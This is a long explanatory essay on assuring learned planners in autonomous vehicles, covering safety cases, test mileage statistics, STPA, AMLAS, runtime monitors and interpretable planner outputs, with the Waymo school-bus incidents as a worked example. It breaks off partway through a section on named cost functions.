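# Assurance of learned decision systems in safety-critical autonomy: where they can be inspected and constrained

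## What assurance of a learned decision system has to show

Driverless taxis, drones and warehouse robots have to decide what to do next many times a second. For decades engineers wrote the code for these decisions by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network to make them. The network uses millions or billions of numerical parameters to turn sensor data into an intended path, and nobody can tell from the parameters why it returned that path. Safety assurance means giving people justified confidence that a machine will not cause unacceptable harm. Aviation and nuclear power have practised it for generations, mostly on designs that a patient reviewer could read.

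Hand-written planning code might contain a rule for passing a delivery van double-parked in the lane ahead: if the van has stood still for five seconds and the oncoming lane is clear for eighty metres, pull out, leave a metre of space and stay under 25 km/h. A reviewer can object that eighty metres is too short where oncoming cars travel at 60 km/h, and a tester can write a case for every branch. A learned planner, meaning a trained model that turns sensor data or a description of the scene into an intended path or action, contains no such rule. Training has adjusted its parameters until its paths resemble good ones. It may well handle the van better than the rule does, for example by hanging back when the van's door starts to open, a case the programmers never thought to write down. But a reviewer has no written distance to check, and if the planner pulls out too early one time in fifty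 thousand, nobody can trace the fault to a line of code.

Developers accept this for practical reasons. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how the industry built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and watch traffic lights, until nobody could maintain the whole system. Waymo now prefers a few large models, though it warns that a single network running from pixels to steering risks becoming a black box. Another reason is that the task itself is never fully specified. A person driving from York to London fills in many details that nobody specified, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that automation moves those decisions to the machine. Because nobody wrote the details down, reviewers have no document to check the machine's decisions against.

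That missing document explains much of why assuring a learned system differs from assuring a conventional one. The established standards include ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and DO-178C for aircraft software. In an abstract for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Simon Burton of the University of York lists the assumptions behind them: engineers can break a safety goal down into explicit requirements, trace each requirement through the design to a test, and build deterministic behaviour that they can validate against a specification. Opaque components trained on data and working in an open world put all of these assumptions in doubt. Determinism may be the smallest problem, since a network with frozen parameters can return the same path every time it gets the same input. Stating which path was right is harder. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues,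 2021) makes this point about perception, where developers use machine learning precisely because nobody can succinctly state the wanted relation between input and output, which leaves a verifier with nothing to verify against.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, compare AI-based autonomy with the level of integrity that conventional safety-critical systems reach. They attribute the gap to uncertainty in the assurance argument itself. They propose extending the conventional methods and combining the extensions in one framework, which they expect to go only "some way" towards reducing the gaps.

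### The safety case and the conditions it covers

Engineers set out assurance in a safety case, a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some regulators and standards require one. Jackson and colleagues compare this kind of argument with how people come to trust a new skyscraper. Each tower is unique and harmless tests reveal little, so confidence comes from analyzing its stability under the loads engineers foresee.

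The safety argument for a software-controlled machine is a chain of claims. For the double-parked van, the claims might be that the sensors detect an oncoming car far enough away, in rain as well as sunshine; that the planner, given that detection, stays behind the van; and that if the self-driving car has already begun to pull out, its brakes stop it in time. Each claim needs its own support, from mathematical proof where possible and from testing or expert inspection elsewhere, and if one fails, the conclusion is unsupported. This is a reason to argue about the whole system rather than only the neural network, as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does. Confidence in a safety case depends on how far it convinces experts, which is an obvious weakness, and Jackson and colleagues grant that the method lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing.

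For an autonomous vehicle, the developer defines the stated use as an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. Evidence from one domain does not automatically apply to another. Waymo's published crash comparisons cover surface streets in five US urban areas. They leave out freeways because the company has too few miles there, and they include no appreciable snowfall. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

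Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model encounters in use and those it was trained and tested on. A car trained in Phoenix that encounters snow has left both its design domain and its training data. Shift is harder to deal with when the car leaves its training data but stays within its design domain. This can happen because people write the design domain as a short list of conditions, while the training data contain whatever the fleet recorded. For example, an unfamiliar delivery robot on the pavement or a camera lens that has slowly clouded can put a learned planner outside its training data, even on a dry afternoon in a permitted street.

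### How far test mileage goes

Why not simply drive the car a long way and count the crashes? Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of covering n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, that chance has to be no more than 5%, which requires rn to reach −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so r is 0.00000001 and the distance is

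3.0 / 0.00000001 = 300 million miles,

without a single fatal crash. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses the same figure. Jackson and colleagues give 275 million miles, which corresponds to a slightly higher human rate of 1.09 per 100 million. One fatal crash along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million. All this establishes only that the machine is no worse than people. Showing a rate five times lower would take 1.5 billion miles with no deaths.

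These distances once looked out of reach. In 2021 Jackson and colleagues compared them with Waymo's 20 million miles. Koopman estimated that they would take about twenty years to drive at 50,000 paid rides a week, which now looks too long. Waymo, the largest operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, and Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported in late October that the total had passed 300 million. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would take about 75 weeks to drive another 300 million.

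The largest fleet has now covered the distance in the textbook calculation, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. It reports those crashes together with serious injuries rather than separately. The company also advises against using national averages as a benchmark, such as the figure of one per 100 million, because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

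Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to the code invalidates the mileage statistics gathered before it. Learned planners change routinely. Waymo describes a continuing cycle of collecting difficult cases from the road, retraining its models on them and validating the result, and its published rates pool nearly all releases to date. The company defends pooling on the grounds that smaller portions of data have less statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled even different manufacturers' systems when studying a technology such as automatic braking. That is a fair defence of an estimate of what the fleet has done so far, but a weaker basis for trusting next month's release. A release that serves for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper bound on its fatality rate is about 19 per 100 million miles, nineteen times the human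 figure. "Invalidates" is probably too strong, since a retrained planner usually has much in common with its predecessor, but the mileage does not establish how much.

Much of the difficulty comes from counting the rarest event. Less severe crashes are far more common, so they allow conclusions much earlier. The table applies the same calculation to the outcomes Waymo tracks. The last column gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without any such crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate.

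| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | about 0.01 (national) | not reported separately | 300 million |

Real fleets have some of these crashes, so they need more miles than the last column gives, but the differences are large enough that this matters little. Waymo reports that 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to show statistically significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes. That distance was too short to draw a conclusion about serious-injury crashes. A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 of them and Waymo had none, but an average driver would also have none about 30% of the time by chance.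 The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger across all five areas, where Waymo had about three such crashes and the human benchmark predicts 58.

This is a good reply to the mileage objection. It also weakens the retraining objection, because a fleet this size can test a single release against the serious-injury benchmark within about a month. The figures are the operator's own, but the underlying crash reports are public, the methods have passed peer review, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reaches a conclusion in the same direction. The human injury rate includes an upward correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's.

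Data on frequent events such as injuries cannot show on their own that deaths have fallen too. That inference assumes that the ratio of severe to mild crashes is roughly the same for a machine as for human drivers. Waymo's breakdown by crash type gives some reason to doubt this, because the improvement is uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes are down only 48%. If a machine's mix of crash types differs from that of human drivers, the share of its crashes that are fatal may differ too.

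Some failures barely show up in crash records. In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed a Waymo recall over a software fault that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) opens its argument with this case. A car can do this many times without hitting a child, but it is still breaking a rule that has no exceptions, and a crash rate far below the human average does not excuse that. Waymo does not claim that it does. It uses its safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough" before putting it on the road, and uses the mileage afterwards to check that process.

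### Five properties of a deployed system

Dai and colleagues work in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In a paper revised in May 2026, they treat assurance as a property of the whole system in use, where each action changes the situation the next one has to deal with. They set five requirements for assurance.

Feasibility means that a plan meets all hard constraints over its whole length. A hard constraint is a condition that every executed action must meet, such as staying on the road, unlike a preference, which the planner may trade off. Two flight paths that end well apart but pass too close to each other halfway are infeasible, even if they save a lot of fuel. Robustness to shift means that the system still performs acceptably when conditions differ from those in its training data. In air traffic, for example, storms may close part of the airspace just as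 surveillance degrades and the remaining routes fill up.

The other three concern what happens when something starts to go wrong. Detectability means that measurements reveal the problem in time, for example through a rising rate of near misses across a fleet of cars. Recoverability means that the system can carry on or stop safely. In Dai and colleagues' inventory example, if a threshold is breached, the warehouse returns to a simple rule of reordering up to a fixed stock level. If the breaches persist, a person has to authorise further action. Auditability means that people can later reconstruct what happened, so Dai and colleagues ask for every escalation to be logged with the system's state, the trigger, the action and the rationale.

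The paper is conceptual and does not test whether systems with all five properties have fewer accidents. It also sets no general thresholds for how much of each property is enough. Its most useful requirement is that, before an operator gives a system more autonomy, each property should have a measurable signal, a control action fixed in advance and a named owner responsible for escalation. For feasibility on the road, this would mean a measured margin to the nearest violation, a planned response when that margin shrinks too far, and a named person responsible for the response.

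### Control points

A signal of this kind must come from the machine or the organisation around it. A control point is a place in a system's decision path where people or software can read, check or change a signal in time to affect the outcome or hold someone to account for it. Crash statistics come too late to prevent the crashes they count, but they can be available in time to inform the decision on the next release.

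Reading a decision system helps people find the causes of its behavior and assign responsibility, while constraining it prevents particular outcomes. An engineer may see on a display that the planner has classed a double-parked van as moving traffic, but the car will still wait behind the van. Software that rejects every path into an occupied oncoming lane constrains the car without any information about why the planner proposed the path. Such a constraint works only if somebody has specified the outcomes to prevent correctly and the sensor data are accurate. An operator who can't also read the system may block the same bad proposal every day and never learn its cause.

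Between the sensors and the people who answer for the machine, there are seven places where one or both of these powers are available:

- Engineers can inspect a planner's description of the scene, its scores for alternative paths and the features inside its network.
- Some models write out reasons or state facts about the scene, which people and software can compare with the action that follows.
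- A separate program can check a proposed action and block it or put a safer one in its place.
- In a transport model, which turns random samples into finished plans step by step, developers can impose constraints while the plan is still taking shape.
- Monitors can watch the system in operation and hand control to a simpler controller or a person.
- Before deployment, engineers can prove properties of the software and search for the situations that break it.
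- Regulators and operators can decide which records the company keeps, where the machine may work and which changes may go into service.

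## How control points are identified

Engineers find control points by starting from a harm and working back to the commands that could cause it. For example, on 12 January 2026, about a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, one of its cars, with nobody inside, approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had stopped and extended its stop arm, a folding sign that tells traffic to halt. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and the report describes no broken part. The brakes held the car,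 the question reached the assistant, and the car acted on the answer.

### From losses to unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Unfolding its legs produced a false touchdown signal, and the software responded as designed by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

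The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. In the school bus example, losses include a child's injury or death and an injury to somebody in a car behind. The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. "The car moves past a bus that is loading children" is a hazard because, in the worst case, a child steps out. "The camera misses the stop arm" is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step because naming one early makes it easy to overlook others, such as a remote assistant's wrong answer. Another hazard is that the car brakes sharply in moving traffic for a bus that has no signals on. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, so the car must not move past a loading bus and must not brake sharply without cause.

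The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The brakes and motor are at the bottom. Above them is the software that turns a path into braking and steering, then the learned planner, then the remote assistant, then the company that releases the software and trains the assistants, and finally the regulators. Nobody in this chain controls the bus driver, who operates the stop arm. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its current picture of whatever it controls. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose its commands well. In this case it raises the question of whether an assistant in another state sees enough to judge a stop arm. The preliminary report gives no reason for the wrong answer.

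With the drawing done, the analysts go through each command and ask how it could create a hazard. There are four ways, shown here for the planner's command to stop and stay stopped:

- The planner does not give the command as the car approaches a bus with its stop arm out.
- The planner gives it for a parked bus with no signals on, while another car follows close behind.
- The planner gives it too late for the car to stop short of the bus.
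- The planner ends it too soon, while the stop arm is still out.

The Austin car did the last of these. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, similarly said that a car in Atlanta "failed to remain stopped" in September 2025. NHTSA's newest inquiry also concerns cars that pass buses after slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

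Leveson and Thomas prescribe a fixed wording for each entry, consisting of the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context has to be the true state of the world. "The planner ends the stop too soon while the stop arm is out" is a correct entry, but "while it wrongly classes the signals as off" is not, because it gives one of several possible explanations. Inverting the correct entry gives a constraint on one controller, the planner, which must not end the stop while the stop arm is out. Analysts look for explanations in the final step, when they ask how the planner could break that constraint. For example, a passing lorry might hide the arm, or the software might let a remote answer override the cameras.

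STPA assumes the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. An analyst who excluded the early restart because a person checks it would have excluded the error that occurred in the Austin incident. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of error provably complete, but analysts may still miss contexts in which an error could occur. STPA also assigns no probabilities, so it produces a long list of things to prevent with little indication of where to prevent them.

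### From a constraint to a component's requirement

The planner can satisfy its new constraint only if some component detects the stop arm. Engineers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to assign that job to a component and specify how well it must be done. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first set out the method. Engineers take the system's safety requirements as given and build a safety case for one learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

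In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a car that has to obey stop signs, and the example fits a stop arm with little change. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car meets over the same distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the engineers can turn that chance into a requirement per frame. The detector has to find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it has to place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

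Numbers like these make a requirement testable, but a detector that misses one stop arm in twenty for the whole approach can still score 95% if the tester pools frames from many approaches. At ten frames a second, a 1% limit on false reports allows up to six false frames a minute, so the planner cannot brake on a single frame. It might wait for the detection to persist over three more frames, which takes 0.3 seconds and removes most one-off errors.

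The next stage translates the requirements into a measure for training and testing the model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false reports and position errors. The model has to reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with up to half the sign hidden. Because the score measures position by the overlap of boxes in an image, the engineers also have to show that an acceptable overlap keeps the position error on the road below 1.2 metres. The data then have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the bus, completeness would mean including stop arms half hidden by passing vans, and buses seen from unusual angles.

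AMLAS covers models trained in advance on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues mostly leave generative models aside. This leaves a gap for learned planners. A network that turns camera images directly into a path has no stop-arm detector to which engineers could assign the requirement. They can test the planner's overall driving against the requirement, or they can build a separate detector as a check, which adds a control point that the original design lacked.

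### Four questions for a candidate location

A requirement can often be checked in several places. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers criteria for choosing among them. Koch wrote the criteria for software agents that do office work such as purchasing and has not tested them in practice, but they carry over well to machines that move. For such machines, they reduce to four questions about each place: Is the hazard visible there before harm occurs? Is the rule definite enough to check? Would intervening there change the outcome? Is there a safe alternative to the blocked action?

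Visibility depends on the car's position as well as its sensors. In the Atlanta incident, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus. It stopped at first, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. US buses carry the stop arm on the left, so it was on the far side of the bus from the car. A check that looks only for a stop arm would probably not have flagged the maneuver. A check could have used the bus's crossing arm, which was extended at the front on the side the car came from.

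Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but states differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians (Education Week, 2026). Software can handle these differences if it has the vehicle's location and the road layout. "A safe distance" from the bus is vaguer, and someone has to define it in metres. The school bus rule is still easy by Koch's standards. His example of a hard rule is that a purchasing system must rank suppliers fairly, which he would leave to design reviews, audits and people.

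Blocking an action can cause an accident if the alternative is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software prevented pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, unless its sensors showed that the wheels were on the ground. On a very wet runway the wheels slid instead of spinning up, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end. The alternatives available to a car also vary in safety. If it has already stopped in front of a school bus, it can stay there. Braking hard at speed with a lorry close behind is a worse alternative, though still better than passing the children.

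### The distance that checking uses up

Whether an intervention changes the outcome is largely a matter of distance. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay δ before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs

d = vδ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 7 metres before the brakes act and 16 metres while braking, or about 23 metres altogether. Each further 0.3 seconds of checking adds about 4 metres. That is also the price of waiting for three more camera frames. At the 35 mph limit on the Austin street, the stopping distance rises to about 28 metres.

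If the car detects the stop arm 80 metres away, it has 4.6 seconds before it must brake hard. Gentler braking at 3 m/s² leaves 3.4 seconds, which is still plenty for software. But if a parked lorry hides the bus until the car is 30 metres away, only 1.0 second remains to detect the arm, plan, check the plan and apply the brakes. A check that takes 0.3 seconds uses almost a third of that time. A remote assistant could not help in time, because the car would travel 42 metres while waiting for even a three-second reply.

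If a stationary car wrongly pulls away at 2 m/s² and the brakes take hold only after 1.5 seconds, it stops again after about 3 metres. A check on the decision to restart therefore has far more time than a check on the approach, enough to consult a person or look at several more seconds of video. In Austin, the car was already stationary and could have waited, but it acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer while the stop arms were still out.

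### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Even a check with ample time cannot enforce every kind of rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed this for monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

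Write P(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". A rule that a monitor of this kind can enforce has to satisfy two conditions:

1. If a finite run τ is unacceptable, every longer run that begins with τ is unacceptable too.
2. If a run σ is unacceptable, so is some finite opening stretch of it.

Under the first condition, nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. The monitor therefore cannot let a violation pass on the chance that later behavior will make up for it. Under the second condition, every violation becomes apparent at a definite step, so the monitor has a point at which to act. Rules that apply to each run separately and meet both conditions are safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. An example is "Never pass the bus while its stop arm is out."

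A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the car eventually continues its journey. However long the car has waited behind the bus, it might still set off in the next second, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and halting the car would not make it continue. A car could obey every rule about school buses by never leaving its depot, so developers have to measure separately whether a monitored car still makes progress. Schneider notes that a monitor could also substitute an acceptable step instead of halting the program, but that this would not let it enforce any more rules.

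Every rule that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a computing resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. A moving car poses the same problem, because halting its software does not remove its momentum. To enforce the bus rule, the monitor has to act while the car still has its 23 metres to stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this limit to the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The monitor can prevent the car from setting off, but it can only observe the bus driver putting out the stop arm. If the arm comes out when the car is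 10 metres away at 50 km/h, no check can make the car stop in time, so the written rule has to state what the car should do instead.

Schneider also identifies rules that no monitor can check from a single run. For example, whether information passes from one variable to another depends on what the second would have been if the first had been different. Similarly, a recording of one successful stop cannot show whether the planner stopped because of the stop arm. To find out, somebody has to run the scene again with the arm changed.

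### Testing whether a signal produces the behaviour

The need for this test became clear in imitation learning, where a model is trained to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, because the light is on whenever the driver brakes. When the network drives, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked learns to attend to the pedestrian instead.

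De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. The networks predicted the expert's choices almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. But when the networks controlled the task, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed outright. In Pong, the network with this input predicted the expert better but played worse. Another team found the same pattern in a driving simulator. A planner given the car's past positions scored better on held-out recordings than one without them, but it covered 145 units of distance against the other's 269 and had about twice as many collisions. This evidence is weaker than that from the games, because the collision counts varied widely and nobody confirmed that the planner was copying its own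 past actions.

De Haan and colleagues remedied this by intervening. They trained one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, with the rest switched off. They then either ran it with different subsets or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the network's choices varied most between subsets, and kept the subset that led to the best behaviour. Recordings alone could not have identified that subset, because the misleading cue fits them just as well.

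A planner could learn a similar shortcut for school buses by stopping whenever the cars ahead have stopped. In most recordings this would look like obeying the stop arm, but it would fail when the planner's car is the first to arrive, as the Waymo car was. To test for the shortcut, engineers can take a scene in which the planner stops and either replace the extended arm with a folded one while leaving the queue of cars, or remove the queue while leaving the arm extended. Replacing the arm is usually better than blanking it out, because a blank patch is unlike anything in the training data and might change the path for that reason alone. If the path stays the same with the arm folded, the planner may still be relying on the flashing red lights, so the engineers have to change the lights and the arm separately and together.

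Similar tests apply to a signal added to the planner, such as a written statement that the stop arm is out. Suppose a check uses these statements to change the path in 50 of 1,000 test scenes, and the driving improves. The statements may have helped to choose better paths, or the planner may have been about to do badly in those 50 scenes, so that almost any other path would have been better. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations with two comparisons. One gives each scene the statements that belong to another scene. The other, a matched control, switches to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without using the statements to choose that path. In the experiment, the gain over the matched control was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The control is demanding because it benefits from the statements' selection of which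 scenes to change. Comparing against it therefore measures only whether the statements also help to choose the new path.

### The school bus, location by location

The table applies the four questions and the causal test to the places where people or software could intervene when a car is about to pass the bus.

| Location | What people or software can read | What they can change | How it can fail |
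|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description, path scores and internal features | Whether the planner has registered the bus and its stop arm, and how it scores the paths that stop | The training data, the detector or the scoring | The arm is on the far side of the bus, or the planner registers it and relies on the queue of cars instead |
| Written reasons and stated facts | A statement such as "school bus ahead, stop arm out" | Software can reject a path that contradicts the statement | The statement is false, or it is true and has no effect on the path |
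| Check on the proposed action | Whether the path passes the bus while the arm is out | The check can block the path and keep the car stationary | The check relies on the same faulty detection as the planner, or finishes too late |
| Plan during generation | Where the half-formed path ends in relation to the bus | Software can push the path to end short of the bus | The position of the bus is wrong, or the car is already too close for any path to stop in time |
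| Monitoring and handover | A restart while the arm is out, or a conflict between the cameras and a remote answer | A monitor can hold the car and call a person | The person gives a wrong answer, as in Austin, or the car is moving too fast to wait for one |
| Proofs and tests before deployment | How the software behaves across many simulated buses | Engineers can repair the software or withhold the release | No test includes a bus seen from a side street |
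| Records, permissions and changes | Vehicle logs, bus camera footage and reports from school districts | Regulators and operators can restrict where the cars drive or require a repair | Action comes after the first violations, and the repair may miss their cause |

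## Readable scene descriptions, path scores and internal features

How the developer divided up the software largely determines whether an engineer can find out if a planner has registered a school bus. Some developers build one module to detect objects, another to predict where they will go, a planner to choose a path and a controller to turn the path into steering and braking. People designed the format in which these modules exchange data, so an engineer investigating a missed bus can look for it in the detector's output. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this the main advantage of modules because it lets engineers pinpoint the one that failed.

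The fixed formats also lose information. A typical detector gives every possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. As Sadat, Casas and colleagues point out in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), a solid object that scores just under the threshold therefore never reaches the planner. Teams also tune each module to its own target. Zeng, Luo and colleagues note in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) that the usual detector score counts every road user equally, although those close enough to cut in or stop suddenly matter far more for planning. A team can therefore raise its detector's score without improving the driving.

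### One network, or one network with readable outputs

Tesla and the British company Wayve avoid these interfaces by training one network that runs from sensor data to the car's next movement. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who heads the company's AI team, argues for this approach with examples. In one, a Tesla waits for some chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road. In a similar scene, some geese are standing on the road, and the car backs up and drives around them. The two cases differ in how the birds' legs move, and a modular system could use that difference only if somebody had thought to build what he calls a "chicken leg detector". In another example, the car can avoid a puddle only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the cameras have a clear enough view to tell,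 and he doubts that separate rules can weigh these factors together.

Elluswamy roughly estimates that the network takes in two billion tokens (small units of data) for every two numbers it outputs, one for steering and one for speed. With so many inputs, the network can easily learn a spurious correlation, like the dashboard light in the braking example. Tesla's main remedy is to train it on unusual driving situations collected from its large fleet.

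Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, defends the same design in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says Wayve could show its system to the media in Tokyo four months after first driving there because one network trained on many countries and vehicles adapts quickly. He concedes that five or ten years ago critics could reasonably call such networks uninterpretable, but thinks engineers now have good tools for studying them. He also considers it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to one line of code or one cause. He may be right, but customers still have to decide whether to trust the system. Nissan plans to put it in a van by March 2028, and Nissan's technology chief told Shirouzu of Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

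Some networks fall between these designs. Developers train them as a whole, but they also output objects, maps and other readable descriptions. Guan, Liu and colleagues observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that such networks are common enough that readers can no longer learn much about a system from the term "end-to-end". Even Wayve's network produces a map of safe paths, according to Shirouzu.

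Waymo has deployed a mixed design of this kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes two components that process sensor data. One quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and the other is a slower vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The parts of the model pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that get their meaning from training and that people cannot read directly. Because the whole chain is trainable, training can use errors in the final path to adjust even the earliest layers. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and road layout elements, which Waymo uses to check paths on board, run simulations efficiently and grade the driving.

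Kendall thinks hybrids, which join a rule-based stack to a learned one, often get "the worst of both worlds". Waymo's system is only partly such a hybrid. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios adds that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo. Waymo's crash record does not settle which approach is safer, because the whole system includes lidar, detailed maps and remote assistants, and nobody can say how much of the record is due to the network's design. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that he would not call either technology safer.

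### What engineers can read and change

An object list has one entry for each road user, with its class, position, size, heading and expected movement. An engineer can look up the double-parked van from the first section and check whether its box is in the right place and its listed speed is zero. The engineer can also delete the van or move it a metre into the lane, then rerun the planner. The list is easy to read because it is short, but it has no entry for things outside its classes, such as the puddle.

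An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and gives each one a probability that something is in it. Sadat and colleagues use cells 0.4 metres wide over an area of 140 by 80 metres, with a separate forecast for every half second up to five seconds ahead. That makes 70,000 cells for each moment and class of road user, so people view the grid as an image and use software to do the counting. The grid has no detection threshold, so an object to which the network assigns a probability of only 20% still appears as a faint patch, and the planner can keep its distance. The layers also separate parked from oncoming vehicles and include road users that the network predicts are hidden from view. An engineer can raise the probability of a hidden pedestrian behind a van and check whether the car slows down. But the grid does not identify individual objects, so two neighbouring patches might be one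 lorry or two cars.

A cost map gives every position a price. Zeng and colleagues built the best-known example, the Neural Motion Planner, at Uber and the University of Toronto, and first presented it in 2019. Their network produces one map for each future time step. If sᵗ is the car's position at step t and cᵗ the map for that step, the planner looks for the path s with the lowest total:

s* = arg min Σₜ cᵗ(sᵗ)

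Finding the path with the lowest total score among all those a car can physically follow is too slow, so the planner samples many paths, adds up the scores along each and picks the one with the lowest total. Training compares the path a human driver took with alternatives and adjusts the network's maps until the human path has the lower total, so nobody labels the scores.

An engineer who raises the penalty on a patch of road can be sure of affecting the decision, because the planner chooses using only these penalties. But the engineer can't tell from a penalty why it was assigned. The oncoming lane may have a high penalty because a car is approaching, or only because human drivers seldom go there.

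A high score against a position isn't a hard constraint either. The Neural Motion Planner keeps every score between −1,000 and +1,000 and chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose a path of ten steps crosses a forbidden position once, scoring +1,000, and scores −200 at each of the other nine steps. Its total is −800. A lawful path that scores −50 at every step totals −500, so the planner takes the forbidden one. To rule out the forbidden path, somebody has to remove it from the candidates.

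If the car did something dangerous, the candidate paths can show engineers whether the planner generated a safe path and scored it badly or never generated one. The two faults need quite different repairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much room there is for scoring errors. Its planner generates 50 paths per scene, and the one it selects is on average only the 16.7th closest to what the human driver did.

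### How one cost changes the path

Some planners build each path's score from costs that people have named. *QuAD* (2024), a planner that uses lidar and a detailed map, computes

J(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …

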